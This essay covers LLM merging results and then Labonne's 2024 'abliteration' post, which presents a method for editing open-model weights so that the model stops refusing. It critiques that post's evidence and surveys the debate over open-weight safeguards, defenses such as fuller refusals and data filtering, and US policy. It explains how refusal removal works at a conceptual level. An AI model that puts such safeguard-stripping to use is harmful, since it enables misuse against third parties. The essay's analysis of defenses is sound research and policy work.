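In *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, an outside blogger analysed 110 of AutoMerger's results. DARE-TIES produced slightly more very poor models, and SLERP seemed to produce more very good ones, though not on every benchmark. TruthfulQA scores tended to fall as scores on the other benchmarks, especially GPT4All, rose, which is a reason to doubt that they measured general quality. The sample had 61 SLERP merges and 49 DARE-TIES merges, whereas AutoMerger's probabilities of choosing each method would give about 44 and 66, so the sample was probably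 not random. The blogger also warned about selection bias.

The analysis compares the two methods with each other but doesn't compare any merge with its parent models, so it can't show whether merging improved anything. The most common first model in the merges was StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, itself a merge. AutoMerger therefore used the kind of model that Labonne had advised people to avoid.

Hugging Face later replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks with ones that were harder to game, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* preserves the first version, with results last updated in July 2024. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard had been retired, and recommended others, the first of which ranks models by human votes.

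### Where merging helps

The best test of merging strangers' models is from Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four models from the Llama and Qwen families, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged random selections with six methods. They then measured accuracy on 16 benchmarks. Only the oldest method, task arithmetic, gave reliable gains. It adds the fine-tuning changes from all the versions to the original model, without trimming or voting. The table shows how often merges beat the original model, with the average change in percentage points in brackets:

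| Models merged | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% (−0.02) | 78% (+0.11) |
| 4 | 88% (+0.50) | 85% (+0.14) |
| 6 | 100% (+0.74) | 87% (+0.18) |
| 12 | 100% (+1.02) | 75% (+0.13) |

Task arithmetic did no better than chance when merging two models, the number in most of Labonne's examples. Merging all 12 versions beat the best single version for three of the four models, but fell 0.58 points short for Llama 3.1 8B. On average, only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat the original model on their own, so the merges combined mostly weak models. TIES may have stayed close to the original partly because its settings scaled its changes down to a tenth. Hitit and colleagues did not test SLERP, DARE or passthrough.

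*Souper-Model* (2025) tests DARE and TIES and reports that both lowered scores on benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and long documents. The paper promotes a competing method, which uses benchmark results to choose the models to merge, so its comparison isn't neutral.

Merging looks more useful when one developer controls all the models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixes the base and assistant versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B in different proportions. With a plain weighted average, raising the assistant's share from 30 to 90 percent increased the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 39 to 78. It also widened the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, which grew from 7 to 23 percentage points on one set of reasoning tasks. The mathematics score peaked at an 80 percent share, slightly above its value at 90. A developer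 can choose a compromise between these qualities without training a new model.

Labonne's team at Liquid AI uses merging in a similar way, as the last stage of post-training for LFM2. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, the team trained several candidates for LFM2-VL-3B, which handles images as well as text, with slightly different data or schedules. It tested them on its own benchmarks and used a linear merge to combine the best ones, hoping to balance image and text skills. The team knew how each candidate had been trained, which Labonne could not know about the models he merged to make Marcoro14. He also kept merging public models in his own projects, and used one of the merged models in his June 2024 post on refusals.

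## The 2024 post on removing refusals and the dispute over open-model safeguards

Labonne published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, his post about that merged model, on Hugging Face on 13 June 2024. Abliteration is the popular name for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Labonne claimed that the technique could "uncensor" any language model without retraining it. He called refusals crucial for preventing misuse, but complained that heavy censorship made Meta's Llama 3 assistants less flexible.

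### Origins and spread

The post applied a finding from interpretability research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one internal signal, and that the models mostly stopped refusing when it was removed. Labonne worked from an earlier blog post by the same team and from code that a developer known as FailSpy had adapted from the team's. He said he had mostly simplified FailSpy's version to make it easier to understand.

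Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that different kinds of refusal have distinct internal signals, so the original explanation was too simple. The weakness remains, however, because interfering with any of these signals had nearly the same overall effect.

The post probably spread because it made a research result usable. Unlike earlier ways of removing refusals, the method did not require further training on examples of harmful answers. Labonne explained it for people outside the field, supplied code they could run, and linked the post from a course that was already popular. He also presented the method as a general way to change a model's behavior, noting that FailSpy had used it to give a model a melancholic conversational style.

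### The evidence in the post

Labonne concluded that the edit had worked after reading the model's answers to only four harmful requests. A model that still refused a third of such requests would answer all four about one time in five. He had also used those four requests to choose between possible edits, which makes a lucky result more likely. Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests and had a second model judge whether the answers were harmful, since an answer can avoid the usual refusal phrases and still be useless.

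The edited model scored lower than the original on every benchmark Labonne ran. He then trained it further with preference alignment, which recovered most of the loss but did not improve its mathematics score on GSM8K. He suggested that the training data needed more mathematics. He did not give the unedited model the same extra training, so the comparison may understate the lasting damage. He also did not report retesting the model for refusals, although developers often train models to refuse during preference alignment.

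Arditi and colleagues found less damage. For the largest model in each of the five families they studied, scores on GSM8K and two tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points for these models. The team thought this made sense because TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which models often refuse to discuss. Labonne had edited a merged model instead of a developer's own assistant, but one example isn't enough to tell whether this explains the difference.

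Labonne recommended the final model to people who "don't need censorship". He concluded that the technique demonstrates "the fragility of safety fine-tuning and raises ethical considerations", but did not discuss those considerations.

### Arguments for letting users remove refusals

Published work on abliteration mostly addresses the technique, or open-weight models in general, rather than responding to Labonne. The arguments below are therefore part of the wider debate, even where they apply to his post.

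Labonne argued that refusals make a model less flexible. A cautious assistant may, for example, refuse a novelist's harmless question about poisoning. But abliteration targets refusals in general, so it also removes justified ones. A developer who only wants fewer needless refusals can instead train the model on preference pairs in which the better answer helps with a harmless request. Labonne gave no example of a harmless request that Llama 3 had refused, and he did not measure how often it refused such requests.

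Another argument is that users should control the software on their own computers, and that a built-in refusal imposes a company's policy on someone else's machine. This fits Labonne's preference for models that people own. Businesses also value control for practical reasons. According to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, the Business Software Alliance told Congress in December 2026 that open-weight models lower the cost of AI. But control over a model also gives its user power over other people. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that users can do whatever they like with open weights, including launching cyberattacks, and the victims of an attack have no say in how the attacker configures a model.

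Open weights also help researchers, including those who study safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" because many outsiders can inspect and attack them. Arditi and colleagues could not have made their discovery without access to the weights. The institute also warns that users can remove safeguards from open models quickly and cheaply, and that harmful capabilities can spread irreversibly. The benefits to research are a stronger reason to publish the finding than to simplify the method for beginners, though a simple tutorial can also bring new people into interpretability.

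Arditi and colleagues made a different case for publication. People already knew that fine-tuning could remove safeguards, so the team believed its method did not "substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing weights. They acknowledged that the method made removal slightly easier, needing less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion weights. Their argument depends partly on how dangerous the models are, and they thought the risk from 2024 models might be fairly low but could soon become significant.

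Open models have since moved closer to the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK institute estimated the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months. Even if abliteration added little to the risk in 2024, it can do more harm when applied to a more capable model.

### Arguments for stronger limits

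Critics say that simpler methods allow more people to misuse a model. Removing safeguards once took an informed and persistent person, but "nowadays it's much easier for the average person", Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago said in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Others reply that most harmful projects require more than a chatbot that doesn't refuse, such as materials, money or practical skill. This argument is good when models provide little beyond what a search engine can find, but it gets weaker as they become able to do more of the work themselves.

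Safeguards are also unreliable before anyone removes them. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help to users posing as people preparing terrorist acts. Someone who thinks refusals matter little can cite this result, but about two thirds of the responses did not give such help, and a model edited to remove refusals may give it. CTC Sentinel argues that a model's abilities limit how much harm it could assist, while how readily it complies determines how much of that help it gives.

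The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, argued in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that released weights can't be recalled. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model, but people who already have it can share it by other means, and the developer can't see how they use it. NTIA noted that users can also get around the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly written prompts or by fine-tuning them through a company's own service, but it judged that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. A company that discovers a weakness in a closed model can also fix it for every user, whereas a fix to an open model reaches only those who download the new version.

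A person who downloads a modified copy may not know that it has lost its safeguards. Labonne labelled his edited model clearly, but nothing forces anyone else to keep the label. An edited model can also be merged into later models, as happened with Marcoro14, whose later merges did not carry Labonne's warning about contamination. Hosting sites could require labels or test uploads for missing refusals. This would help honest users choose a model, but it would not stop someone who wanted an unrestricted one.

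### Fuller refusals

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they are short and sound alike. They trained models to refuse at greater length, with a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and an ethical explanation. They wanted to spread the signal for refusal more widely through the model, so that removing it would damage other abilities.

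The training set had 10,000 examples: 4,289 harmful requests with fuller refusals that GPT-4o had written, and 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers to keep the models useful. The team trained three small models, applied abliteration to the originals and to the newly trained versions, and asked each of them 550 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage that each model refused:

| Model | Original | Original after abliteration | Fuller refusals | Fuller refusals after abliteration |
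|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then did more damage to the protected models than to the originals. Llama 2 lost another 4.6 points on MMLU, and only 89.1 percent of its answers were coherent. The smallest Qwen model lost 5.2 points and became much worse at predicting ordinary text. This is partly an advantage for a defense, because an attacker gets a less useful model.

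Fuller refusals held up well against the attack the team tested, but the models were small and already old. The experiment also doesn't show whether these refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning, the older way of removing safeguards. One drawback of the design is that the model gives some background on a harmful topic before it refuses to help.

Two newer papers, Truong's *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) and *INSEP* (2026), propose other defenses. *INSEP* tries to make refusal inseparable from the rest of the model's processing. It also compares how researchers have evaluated earlier defenses. Each team chose its own set of attacks, so a defense with a higher score than one in another paper isn't necessarily stronger.

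### Removing dangerous material from training

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous things in the first place. If it succeeds, removing the model's refusals won't expose that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with existing defenses added after pre-training, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

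Yarin Gal, the senior author, called the work "a significant stride" in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025). But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it. Filtering therefore protects best against users who don't already have the information and can't easily find it. It also can't help with models whose weights are already public.

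Hacking is harder to filter out than facts about biology because it draws on general programming skill. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit it in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters released in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in a middle stage of training on general data and in the later reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both stages but kept the general programming tasks.

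The company measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
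| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and that its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders need capable open models, for example to check old code that rarely gets a security review.

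This is better evidence than most developers provide because it compares the same model with and without the cuts. Yet neither Maier nor Constantin reports testing whether users could restore the missing skill by training the model on hacking material, a test *Deep Ignorance* applied to biology. An attacker may not need that training, given the model's score of 81 percent.

### What governments ask for

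In its 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the US government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict those then available. The report concluded that the evidence could neither justify restrictions nor rule them out for good. NTIA proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence, act on the results, and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

The report did not ask developers to withhold weights or make their safeguards permanent. According to its chapter on *Policy Approaches*, developers, independent auditors and AI platforms could provide useful information for monitoring. AI platforms presumably include hosting sites, but the report did not propose that these sites remove edited models. Hugging Face, the largest such site, had urged NTIA in its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) not to confuse the technology's own risks with the risks of releasing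 it in a particular way.

The Trump administration took a different approach in August 2026, when it showed leading companies a framework for testing new models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review is voluntary. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, says that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, but that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities advance sharply. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In October it was still unpublished, and it remained unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

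From what is known, the framework places no requirements on open-weight developers for now, and the reports mention no duties for hosting sites. This leaves the government with less information than NTIA wanted, since NTIA's plan depended on evidence about both open and closed models. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, suggested that open models may be exempt because anyone can strip their safeguards, so reviewing those safeguards would achieve little. The same fact can also be a reason to review open models before release, since that is the last point at which a developer can hold one back, and testers can measure what it is able to do without its safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argued against the exemption, which also seems to cover the Chinese models that many American companies use.

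Other proposals fall between free release and a ban. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter conditions for more capable models, and perhaps releasing the weights of some future ones only to verified users. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop its own safer open models because most of the capable ones are Chinese. American rules for developers would not apply directly to the Chinese models. In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.
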